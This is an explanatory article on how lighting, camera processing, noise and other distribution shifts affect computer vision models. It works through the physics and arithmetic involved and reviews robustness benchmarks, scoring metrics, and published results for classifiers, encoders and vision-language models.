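# Robustness of computer vision to changes in appearance and lighting, and performance across several vision tasks

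## What changes in an image when the light, the object or the camera changes?

Computer vision extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph shows, where they are and how far away they are. Nearly all current systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on example images until the network's answers are right often enough. A vision system is robust if it still works when the light, the object's appearance, the background, the weather or the camera differs from what the training images contained. Robustness matters outside the laboratory, where a car has to detect pedestrians at dusk in the rain as well as at noon, and a household robot has to find the same cup in a bright kitchen and in a dark one.

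A network receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each usually represented by three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. People rarely notice how much these values vary, because human vision compensates for changes in the light. A white shirt still looks white when its wearer steps out of lamplight into the sun, although the light reaching the eye has changed a great deal.

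Moses and colleagues, in *Face Recognition* (1994), found that pictures of one face under different lighting or from different angles almost always differed more than pictures of different people did. Image encodings that emphasised horizontal features coped better with changes in lighting, but a system that only compared such encodings would still fail on up to 30% of the faces. Later software overcame much of this problem. Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues, in *Face Recognition Algorithms surpass humans matching faces across changes in illumination*, tested eight algorithms against people at deciding whether two differently lit photographs showed the same face, and found that algorithms did better.

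### From the lamp to the sensor

Light from a source strikes a surface, which reflects part of it towards the camera. A lens focuses this light onto a sensor, and a small processor turns the sensor's readings into a picture. According to Nayar (2025), in *Radiometry and Reflectance*, three quantities outside the camera determine the brightness of a point: the illumination, the orientation of the surface, and its reflectance, meaning how the material redirects light.

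A small lamp of strength J delivers J cos θ / r² of light per unit area to a surface at distance r that is tilted away from it by an angle θ. Tilting the surface 60 degrees away from the lamp halves the light, and doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter. An evenly painted ball therefore has a bright side and a dark side, and moving the lamp to the opposite side of the ball swaps them.

Colour comes in as a product. *PIE-Net* (2022), a paper on separating an object's own colour from its shading, gives the usual equation for a matte surface:

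I = m(n, l) ∫ ρ(λ) e(λ) f(λ) dλ

I is the value the camera records in one colour channel. The factor m depends on the surface's direction n and the light's direction l. The integral adds up contributions across the visible wavelengths λ and contains the reflectance ρ, the light's spectrum e and the camera's sensitivity f. With white light and an idealised sensor, the expression simplifies to I = R × S, where R is reflectance and S is shading.

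The camera records only the product of the light's strength and the surface's reflectance, which causes much of the difficulty in reading a scene from an image. A dark surface that reflects 20% of a light of strength 100 sends back 20 units, and so does a pale surface that reflects 80% of a light of strength 25. Colour also depends on both the light and the surface. In *Light and physics*, an undated draft textbook chapter, Durand explains that a red apple under pure green light looks nearly black because there is almost no light it can reflect. Nayar calls the task of reading a scene from such values severely under-constrained, since each pixel supplies one measurement and the scene has many unknowns. A theorem shows that no function of an image can both tell objects apart and stay the same under all lighting.

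Real surfaces don't follow the equation exactly. Polished metal or a wet apple concentrates reflected light near the mirror direction, producing a highlight that moves across the surface as the viewer moves. Light also bounces between surfaces, so a red wall tints the white floor beside it. Fog between the object and the lens scatters some of the object's light away from the camera and scatters other light into it, which makes the image paler. Distant objects lose contrast first, and thick fog can obscure the whole scene.

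In clear air, moving the camera away from a surface does not dim it in the image. Nayar derives this from two effects that cancel. As the camera moves away, each pixel covers a larger patch of the surface, but the lens collects less light from each point. Brightness does depend on position within the frame. With a single lens, it falls off as the fourth power of the cosine of the angle from the optical axis, so at 30 degrees it is 56% of its value on the axis. Lens makers and camera software try to correct this falloff.

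### What the camera does to the picture

The sensor's readings look nothing like a finished photograph. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, describe the usual steps that a dedicated chip, the image signal processor, carries out in a few milliseconds:

- The processor subtracts the small positive value that the sensor reports even in total darkness, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours and brightens the corners.
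- Demosaicing supplies missing colours. Each sensor pixel sits behind a single red, green or blue filter, so the processor has to estimate two of the three values at every pixel.
- White balance estimates the colour of the light and divides it out, channel by channel.
- Colour conversion and colour "styles" move the values from the sensor's private colour space to a standard one and then adjust them to taste.
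- Tone mapping squeezes the 1,024 to 16,384 levels of the sensor into the 256 or 1,024 of the output file.
- Noise reduction smooths away grain, and some fine detail with it.
- Gamma encoding bends the brightness scale so that the steps match human perception, and JPEG compression makes the file smaller.

The order varies between makers. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) gives much the same sequence and describes the result as a display-ready image. That choice favours human viewers, and the settings that please a person may not suit a network.

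Much of the processing chain is also proprietary. Two manufacturers may buy the same processor and tune it differently, and Delbracio and colleagues note that some manufacturers sell the same camera with more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. Most phones now also merge a burst of frames into one photograph. A change of phone can therefore alter colour, contrast, sharpness and grain even when the scene stays the same.

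### Exposure: a worked example

Exposure is the amount of light that the sensor collects. It grows in proportion to the shutter time t and falls with the square of the f-number N, which is the focal length of the lens divided by the width of its opening. Photographers measure exposure in exposure value (EV) stops. Each stop doubles or halves the light, so reducing exposure by four stops leaves one sixteenth of it. A third control, ISO, only amplifies the signal after the sensor has collected the light.

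Each control has a side effect, as Durand explains in *Photography and camera 101*. A long shutter time blurs whatever moves, a wide opening throws the background out of focus, and a high ISO amplifies noise. Quite different settings can produce the same brightness, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, built a test collection around this fact. They photographed everyday objects on a table in a blacked-out room, lit at 1,000 lux (roughly an overcast day) or 10 lux (twilight), and changed shutter, opening and ISO one stop at a time. The two light levels are 6.6 stops apart. The 37,558 photographs include many near-identical views taken at the same exposure with different settings.

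What does a loss of four stops do to a pixel? Stops describe physical light, whereas a pixel value is gamma-encoded, so the calculation has to undo the encoding first. With the common approximation of a gamma of 2.2, which Park, Ha and colleagues (2025) use in *DarkQA* to darken test images, a mid-grey pixel of 128 changes as follows:

1. Divide by the maximum: 128 / 255 = 0.502.
2. Raise to the power 2.2 to recover linear light: 0.220, or 22% of white.
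3. Divide by 2⁴ = 16: 0.0137.
4. Raise to the power 1/2.2 and multiply by 255: about 36.

Reducing the light by four stops leaves only 6% of it, but a gamma-encoded pixel keeps 28% of its value. Each stop multiplies the encoded value by about 0.73, so a pixel that starts at 128 falls to 93, 68, 50 and then 36. A tester who forgets the gamma and divides 128 by 16 gets 8, which simulates a loss of almost nine stops.

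Darkening an image also removes detail. Pure white falls from 255 to 72, so the whole picture has to fit into 73 levels instead of 256. Pixels of 20, 21 and 22 all round to 6, and brightening the image later cannot separate them again. Adding light does damage sooner. One extra stop raises a pixel from 128 to 175 and two stops raise it to 240, but a third would raise it to 329, so it clips at the maximum of 255, and a region that has clipped to white loses its detail.

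### Noise: the same four stops

Darkness also makes the picture grainy because light arrives as separate photons at random moments, which no engineering can change. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N / √N = √N.

A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has noise of 100 photons, or 1% of the signal. With four stops less light, it collects 625 photons and the noise falls to 25, which is 4% of the signal. Amplifying the signal sixteenfold restores the original brightness but also raises the noise from 25 to 400, four times the noise in the well-lit image.

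The electronics add read noise, which does not depend on the light. Durand explains in *Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range* that the variances of photon noise and read noise add, so the total variance rises linearly with brightness. In deep shadows, read noise makes the signal-to-noise ratio fall faster than the square-root rule suggests. Suppose the read noise equals 10 photons. It hardly matters at 10,000 photons, but at 625 it lowers the ratio from 25 to 23. Nine stops below 10,000, only about 20 photons arrive, and read noise lowers the ratio from 4.4 to 1.8.

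Simulated tests commonly add random noise of one fixed strength to every pixel. The encyclopedia entry *Schott noise; Shot noise* describes this as physically unrealistic because true noise varies with brightness.

A sensor's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest signal it can record, which is limited by the point at which a pixel is full, and the faintest, which is limited by read noise. Durand puts it at 10 to 12 stops for a phone and about 14 for a large professional sensor, while an outdoor scene with sun and deep shade can exceed 20. A single exposure of such a scene loses detail in either the brightest or the darkest parts. According to Delbracio and colleagues, the small apertures of phones also collect only about a hundredth of the light that a typical single-lens reflex camera gathers.

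### Nuisance factors

A nuisance factor is something that changes the image but not the right answer. The main ones are these:

| Nuisance factor | What varies | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Strength, colour, direction and number of sources | Brightness, colour cast, shading, shadows, highlights |
| Weather | Fog, haze, rain, snow | Lower contrast, hidden distance, streaks, reflections on wet ground |
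| Viewpoint | Position, angle and distance of the camera | Outline, size and visible side of the object |
| Object shape and texture | Design, pose, material, surface pattern | Different looks within one class, such as old and new telephones |
| Background | Surroundings of the object | Different context, and stray coloured light on the object |
| Occlusion | Things in front of the object | Missing parts |
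| Camera settings | Exposure, focus, ISO, processing | Brightness, blur, noise, colour, compression marks |

*Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) puts the same idea into a formula, I = h(g, ξ, ν) + n. The image I depends on the camera's position g, the scene ξ and other nuisances ν, and the error term n covers whatever the model leaves out. The simplest version treats a change of light as one contrast adjustment to the whole image, so it omits cast shadows and light that bounces between surfaces.

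Many robustness tests simplify real changes in appearance by applying corruptions, which are artificial degradations of a finished image, such as noise, blur or fog, usually at graded severities. Corruptions are easy to produce and isolate one factor at a time, but in real conditions several factors usually change together. At nightfall, for example, the light weakens and changes colour, street lamps cast new shadows, and the camera responds with a longer exposure and a higher ISO, which add blur and grain. Darkening a daytime photograph reproduces only the weaker light.

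Whether something is a nuisance also depends on the question. Lighting should not affect whether an object counts as a chair, but it matters when the question is whether a lamp is on. In *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026) object to treating illumination as mere noise. They separate scene information from lighting information and keep a third, shared part for shadows and reflections, which depend on both.

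### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a change in the images between training and use that leaves the correct labels the same. The probability p(x) of meeting an image x changes, but p(y | x), the probability that y is the correct label for that image, does not. Images unlike those in the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Deliberate attacks are a separate subject, because an adversary designs the change to make the system fail.

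The definition is easy to apply to lighting, because a chair under different light is still a chair, in the same place and at the same distance. Applying it to viewpoint takes more care. If the camera moves, the object's class stays the same, but its outline and distance change, and so do the correct answers for those. The rule that connects a picture to its answer stays the same.

Training collections make such shifts likely. Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined the camera data stored with over a billion photographs in 13 well-known collections. Only 3.3% of the photographs still had the three settings they needed, and most of those were taken in well-lit places, indoors or outdoors. The objects in a collection can also be out of date. Most photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection published in 2009, were taken before that year, so most of its telephones are designs that few people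 still carry. A modern phone should get the same label but looks quite different.

Some errors on new images come from inconsistent labels rather than from such a shift. In the same study, models called cups "mugs" and laptops "notebooks" because ImageNet uses those labels inconsistently. Kotseruba and Tsotsos accepted either word; otherwise, these answers would have been counted as recognition errors.

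### Tasks and how to score them

Vision systems answer several kinds of question about an image, and each kind has its own customary measure.

| Task | Output | Usual metric | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | One label for the image | Top-1 accuracy: share of images whose highest-ranked label is correct | Higher |
| Detection | A box and a label for each object | Average precision (AP): precision averaged over all levels of recall | Higher |
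| Segmentation | A region, or a label for every pixel | Intersection over union (IoU): shared area divided by combined area | Higher |
| Depth estimation | A distance for every pixel | AbsRel: average error as a fraction of the true distance | Lower |
| | | Delta-1: share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the truth | Higher |
| Surface normals | The direction each surface faces | Angular error in degrees, as a mean or median | Lower |
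| Visual question answering | An answer in words | Accuracy | Higher |

A small error in position can lower IoU substantially. If the true region is 10 by 10 pixels and a prediction of the same size sits two pixels too far to the right, they share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67.

Detection metrics also use IoU. A predicted box counts as correct only if its label is right and its IoU with the true box passes a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the system finds. A detector that outputs only high-confidence boxes has high precision but low recall, and AP combines the two across all confidence thresholds. However, AP doesn't separate wrong labels from badly placed boxes, so Kotseruba and Tsotsos chose a different metric for their detectors.

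Suppose a depth estimation system places a wall at 4.8 metres when it is actually 4 metres away. The absolute relative error (AbsRel) is 0.2, and the ratio of the two distances, 1.2, passes the delta-1 test. Estimates of 5.2 and 20 metres would both fail that test, but their AbsRel values would be 0.3 and 4. Papers usually report both metrics because delta-1 doesn't distinguish between small and large failures.

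Accuracy in question answering depends on the question format. With four answer options, random guessing scores 25% on average, so a score of 30% shows almost nothing. Open questions avoid this problem, but graders must then decide which answers to accept, such as whether a right answer in the wrong form counts as correct.

### Kinds of model

A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into features, a long list of numbers that other parts of a system use. A small additional network, the head, can turn these features into an answer, such as a class label or a depth map. If the features change sharply in poor light, everything that relies on them is affected.

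A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. It typically joins a vision encoder to a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. Users can ask it for anything they can put into words, but the language model can also produce a plausible answer when the image contributes little. For example, a VLM may still answer "living room" when shown a room too dark to make out.

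A specialist model performs one vision task, such as segmentation or depth estimation, either by design or through its training. A generalist model performs many vision tasks with the same weights. The labels describe what a model does, not how it is built, so a depth specialist and a VLM may contain the same encoder. A VLM is a generalist only to the extent that it performs different tasks, and many VLMs cannot draw bounding boxes. Kotseruba and Tsotsos therefore had to replace detection with a counting task, asking their VLMs how many objects were in the picture. Counting shows whether a model has picked out the objects, but not where it places them.

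## How is robustness measured?

A robustness test compares a model's results on ordinary images with its results on shifted ones. Testers have to decide where the shifted images come from and how to combine the two sets of results, and either decision can change which model looks more robust. Most established tests build on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because researchers have already trained hundreds of classifiers on them.

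### Corrupting existing images

The easiest way to get shifted images is to damage photographs that already have labels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, which are kept apart from the training data. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each comes at five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions.

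Each corrupted image has the same object, background and label as its original, so any loss of accuracy can be attributed to the corruption. One small flaw is that the files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added noise is also slightly compressed. A bigger problem is realism, because ImageNet-C adds fog without accounting for distance and applies the same motion blur to the whole frame. Researchers also disagree about whether such corruptions are still unfamiliar to models trained on web images.

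Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which take account of the scene's depth or shape. Their fog follows the standard optical model:

I = R t + A (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

R is the pixel's value without fog, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β sets how thick the fog is. For example, with fog of brightness 0.9 and β = 0.03 per metre, a dark pixel of 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1) rises to 0.30 at 5 metres, where 86% of the object's light gets through, and to 0.74 at 50 metres, where only 22% does.

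Their motion blur likewise smears near objects more than distant ones, and their added lamps cast shadows. For corruptions that also appear in ImageNet-C, Kar and colleagues set each severity level so that both versions were equally similar to the original image on a standard similarity index. ImageNet photographs come without depth data, so ImageNet-3DCC, the version for those images, uses a depth estimation network, and errors in its estimates carry over into the fog and focus effects. Adding lamps and shadows requires a full 3D model of the scene, which a single web photograph does not provide.

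### Collecting naturally different images

Other tests use images that nobody has altered for the purpose.

| Test | What it contains | What differs from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure | Small, unnamed differences in collection |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes | Style and material |
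| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches of the ImageNet classes | Little of the usual colour and texture |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs of 200 classes that one older network, ResNet-50, got wrong | Selection for difficulty |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of objects from 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet | Viewpoint, background and setting |

These images are realistic, but several things change at once. If a model misses a chair in ObjectNet, the cause could be the angle, the room, an unusual chair or a doubtful label. ImageNet-V2 is the hardest to interpret because nobody set out to change anything. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people did about equally well on the original and the new photographs. The new ones are therefore not simply harder, yet every standard model tested in the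 paper scored lower on them.

Classifiers also did substantially worse on ObjectNet when it was released in 2019. Borji later pointed to possible labelling errors, but Taori and colleagues reported that a substantial drop remained after accounting for them.

No attacker altered the pictures in ImageNet-A, although the dataset is sometimes called "adversarial". Its difficulty depends partly on the network used to filter it, ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Later models therefore quickly closed the gap between their ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy, while progress on the unfiltered datasets was slow.

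Accuracy also depends on the number of classes. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduced an encoder of the same name, trained on billions of captioned web images. Its largest version scores 88.2% on the 113 ObjectNet classes that overlap with ImageNet but 79.0% on all 313. A fair comparison uses the same classes in both test sets, as Taori and colleagues' did. Otherwise, a model can appear to do better on hard images. For example, the same encoder scores 92.6% on the 200 classes of ImageNet-A and 85.4% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

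### Varying one factor in front of the camera

A tester can also keep the scene fixed and change one factor, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos did with exposure in their tabletop photographs in SNAP. The noise and blur come from a real camera, and the object and background cannot explain a change in the model's answer. However, changing a camera setting to adjust brightness also has side effects, such as blur from a long shutter time.

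Staging takes time, so such collections usually cover few scenes. A model's results on a table in a blacked-out room may not hold for a street scene. Computer graphics make it easier to vary one factor at a time. In *Accuracy on the Line*, for example, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested pose estimation, the task of working out an object's position and orientation, on rendered images of objects with altered lighting and texture. However, results on rendered images may not carry over to photographs, a concern Kar and colleagues raise about 3D simulators in general.

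### Drops, shares and corruption errors

Taori and colleagues use two hypothetical models to illustrate the problem of scoring robustness. Model P's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, and model Q's falls from 90% to 76%.

The accuracy drop is ordinary accuracy minus shifted accuracy, which is 5 points for P and 14 for Q. The retained share is shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, which is 94% for P and 84% for Q. P does better on both measures, although Q gets more of the shifted images right. The retained share also doesn't account for guessing. A model that falls from 50% to 25% on questions with four options keeps half of its accuracy, but it may now be answering at random.

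With 15 corruptions at five severities there are 75 drops to combine, and some corruptions are much harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption c, with E for the error rate at severity s:

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] for the model / [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] for AlexNet

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, but its results ranged from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur. The average gives each corruption the same weight, however often it occurs in real use. The right weights would differ between a camera behind a dirty window and one in a well-lit studio.

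A model's mCE also depends on its accuracy on undamaged images. ResNet-50's error on these was 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet. To remove this advantage, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error from its error on corrupted images before dividing. Suppose AlexNet's average error on corrupted images is 80%. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 then implies an average error of about 61%. AlexNet's error has risen by 36.5 points and ResNet-50's by about 37.5, so ResNet-50's relative mCE is slightly above 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern in their real results, where mCE improved a great deal from AlexNet to ResNet but relative mCE did not improve.

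### Effective robustness

Better classifiers tend to do better on shifted images as well, so a high shifted score may only reflect high ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as the accuracy beyond what this tendency predicts:

ρ = A₂ − β(A₁)

A₁ is accuracy on ordinary images, A₂ is accuracy on shifted images, and β(A₁) is the shifted accuracy that a typical model with the same A₁ would reach. β comes from a straight line fitted to 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special robustness technique. The line is fitted to the logarithm of the odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

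Suppose, for illustration, that the shift halves a typical model's odds of being right:

1. Model P's ordinary accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The prediction is 2 to 1, or 66.7%. P actually reaches 75%, so its effective robustness is +8.3 points.
2. Model Q's ordinary accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The prediction is 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. Q reaches 76%, so its effective robustness is −5.8 points.

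Actual values of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 were much smaller. EfficientNet-L2, a network trained with 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points where the trend predicted a loss of 8.6, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

Effective robustness depends on which models set the trend, and a very accurate model has little room to exceed it. The illustrative trend above predicts 90.5% shifted accuracy for a model with 95% ordinary accuracy, so that model's effective robustness cannot exceed 9.5 points. A training technique can also raise effective robustness by lowering ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy with the technique minus the shifted accuracy without it. On one video test, which scored models on their worst answer among neighbouring frames, models hardened against deliberate attacks averaged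 +6.7 points of effective robustness. Their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, meaning they were on average less accurate on this test than the ordinary versions.

A good score on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C is poor evidence that a model will perform well on new photographs. Among the study's non-standard models, average accuracy on corrupted images correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (r = 0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors of robustness to natural shifts, but training on those corruptions did not make models substantially more robust to natural shifts.

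### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues tested how general the trend is, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its ordinary accuracy, on axes stretched near 0 and 100%, and found that the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". For 219 models on ImageNet-V2, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. It explained 97.5% for the rendered objects with altered lighting and texture, though with only 39 models. On most of these shifts, a different architecture, a longer training run or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line.

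Where it holds, ordinary accuracy tells a buyer which of two models will do better after the shift, though both may still lose a lot. Miller and colleagues also published exceptions:

- In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, the shift is a new hospital with different staining and imaging. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) narrowed the spread but did not remove it.
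- Some artificial corruptions broke the pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. Gaussian noise was the clearest case, although fog on the same images followed a line closely.
- Wildlife photographs from new camera locations gave a less regular trend under one way of splitting the data. Under another, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on the wildlife photographs.

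More recent encoders depart from the line on some tests but not on others. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fits simple classifiers to frozen encoders, using 16 labelled ImageNet photographs per class. One classifier combines SigLIP, which was trained on images with text, with DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. It scores 80.1% on ImageNet, and a classifier on a small version of Perception Encoder scores 79.7%. They also score similarly on ImageNet-V2, at 71.5% and 71.7%. On ImageNet-A, however, they score 48.5% and 62.0%, a gap that could not be predicted from their ImageNet accuracy.

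### What the image adds

Vision-language models need a further correction, because they can answer many questions without looking. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, measure this by removing the image and asking the same questions again. They call the difference between the two accuracies the visual gain, and define relative corruption error as the drop divided by that gain:

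RCE = (A_clean − A_corrupted) / (A_clean − A_blind) × 100%

Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, correctly answers 90.2% of the questions in MMBench, a multiple-choice test about pictures. It still answers 42.0% correctly without the pictures, so they add 48.2 points. The most damaging corruption lowers its accuracy by 30.2 points, to 60.0%. Its retained share is therefore about two thirds of its original accuracy. Its relative corruption error is 30.2 / 48.2, or about 63%, which is the fraction of the pictures' benefit that it lost. A relative corruption error above 100% means that the model does worse with corrupted pictures than with none.

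The ratio becomes unstable when the image adds little to accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test that depends more on reasoning, images add only 7.1 points for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. Its average relative corruption error there is −6.8%, meaning it scored slightly higher with corrupted images. The gain is half a point, or about three questions out of 532.

### Averages and rare failures

Saxena and colleagues tested each model under 133 conditions that varied in the kind and degree of image damage. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MMBench, the average drop was 2.5 points, while the worst-case drop was 30.2. They also report a severe-failure rate, the share of conditions under which a model loses more than a tenth of its ordinary accuracy. For this model it is 5.3%, or seven of the 133. If a user's software applies one of those seven to every picture, the user will face that failure every time, which the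 average drop does not show.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking, as in these MMBench results for two open models of similar size, Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-8B. The mCE here uses Gemma 3 as its reference model.

| Measure | Qwen3-VL-8B | Molmo2-8B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 90.2% | 88.4% | Qwen |
| mCE | 70.8 | 78.2 | Qwen |
| Mean relative corruption error | 5.2% | 4.4% | Molmo |
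| Worst-case drop | 30.2 points | 33.9 points | Qwen |
| Severe-failure rate | 5.3% | 4.5% | Molmo |

Qwen does better on mCE partly because it makes fewer mistakes on clean images, whereas relative corruption error measures only the accuracy lost to corruption. Some of these differences are also very small. The severe-failure rates differ by one condition in 133, and with 869 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The worst-case drop is especially sensitive to chance because it depends on a single condition. Adding conditions can increase it but never reduce it, so worst cases from tests of different sizes are not comparable.

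### Scores of current encoders

Researchers score encoders on these collections in two main ways. In a linear probe, the encoder stays frozen and one added layer learns ImageNet's classes from its features. A zero-shot test uses none of the benchmark's training data. The system compares the image's features with those of each class name and picks the closest match, so the encoder needs a matching text encoder.

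*DINOv3* (2025) gives linear-probe results for large encoders, including DINOv2 (DINOv3's predecessor) and SigLIP 2 (SigLIP's successor). All figures are accuracies in per cent, except for ImageNet-C, where they are errors and lower is better.

| Encoder | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | C (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
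| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |

SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and DINOv3 are within a point of each other on ImageNet, but SigLIP 2's corruption error is about 50% higher than DINOv3's. Perception Encoder leads on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. DINOv3 improved on DINOv2 by only 1.1 points on ImageNet but by 12.6 on ObjectNet. Progress has been much slower on ImageNet-V2, where the three newer encoders still score 7.0 to 7.7 points lower than on ImageNet, about the same drop as EfficientNet-L2 had in 2020.

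Detection has its own version of effective robustness. A detector built on frozen DINOv3 features has an average precision of 65.6 on COCO, a standard detection dataset, and 66.4 on COCO-O, which has the same classes under six kinds of shift. Its effective robustness of 36.8 implies that the trend predicted an average precision of only about 30 on COCO-O.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IronViT*, ran more recent zero-shot tests, on mid-sized encoders and without ObjectNet or ImageNet-C:

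| Encoder | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder (L) | 83.6 | 77.9 | 95.3 | 73.5 | 90.2 |
| SigLIP 2 (So400M) | 83.8 | 77.8 | 95.8 | 76.0 | 85.6 |
| C-RADIOv4 (So400M) | 81.1 | 75.1 | 94.6 | 68.9 | 80.9 |
| IronViT (Softmax) | 83.3 | 76.9 | 94.1 | 71.2 | 82.0 |

Differences of a point or two between papers mean little. Perception Encoder's paper gives 89.0% on ImageNet-A for the same L version, and the classifier with 16 examples per class reaches 88.1%. The ranking within this table also depends on the test. SigLIP 2 leads on sketches, and Perception Encoder leads by almost five points on ImageNet-A.

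C-RADIOv4 and IronViT both learned by imitating several other encoders. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) reports zero-shot accuracy only on ordinary ImageNet, where the model of this size scores 82.0%. Huang and colleagues compared IronViT with the largest Perception Encoder, one of the models it imitated. IronViT scored 2.0 points lower on ImageNet and 5.1 points lower on average across the four shifted collections.

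## Are models trained on web images robust, or have they already seen the test conditions?

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network trained on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. Training moves the features of each image towards those of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP can then classify photographs zero-shot, using class descriptions such as "a photo of a banana". SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder learn in a similar way.

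In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a conventional network trained on ImageNet. The two were equally accurate on ImageNet, but their accuracy differed greatly on most of the shifted datasets.

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP (zero-shot) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
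| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The gap on ImageNet-A is partly an artefact, because its images were filtered using ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-101. No such filter explains the gaps of 35 to 51 points on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet. On ImageNet-V2, where the new photographs look much like the original ImageNet ones, CLIP's advantage was under six points.

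Radford and colleagues also fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted collections fell slightly.

CLIP was trained on over 300 times as many images as ResNet-101, it learned from sentences instead of class labels, and its training images came from all over the web. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so a pencil drawing of a banana is unfamiliar to a network trained on it. The web is full of drawings, so CLIP may have done well on ImageNet-Sketch because its training data already included sketches.

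Radford and colleagues checked whether test images had leaked into the training data. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point. However, the check was for near-duplicates, so it would not flag a different drawing of a banana, even though a network could still learn from it what drawn bananas look like.

### Scale, language or data?

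*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its content, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the training objective that matches images to captions.

To isolate the effect of language, the researchers needed the same images with and without text. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, and the researchers recovered the text that users had attached to 463,622 of them. They then trained a CLIP-style model on these images and their text. The model followed the same trend as ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so learning from captions gave it no effective robustness.

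Fang and colleagues also trained models on a larger and more varied collection of Flickr photographs, without matching images to text. These models were about as robust as CLIP-style models trained on the same collection. They concluded that the more diverse training data was the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

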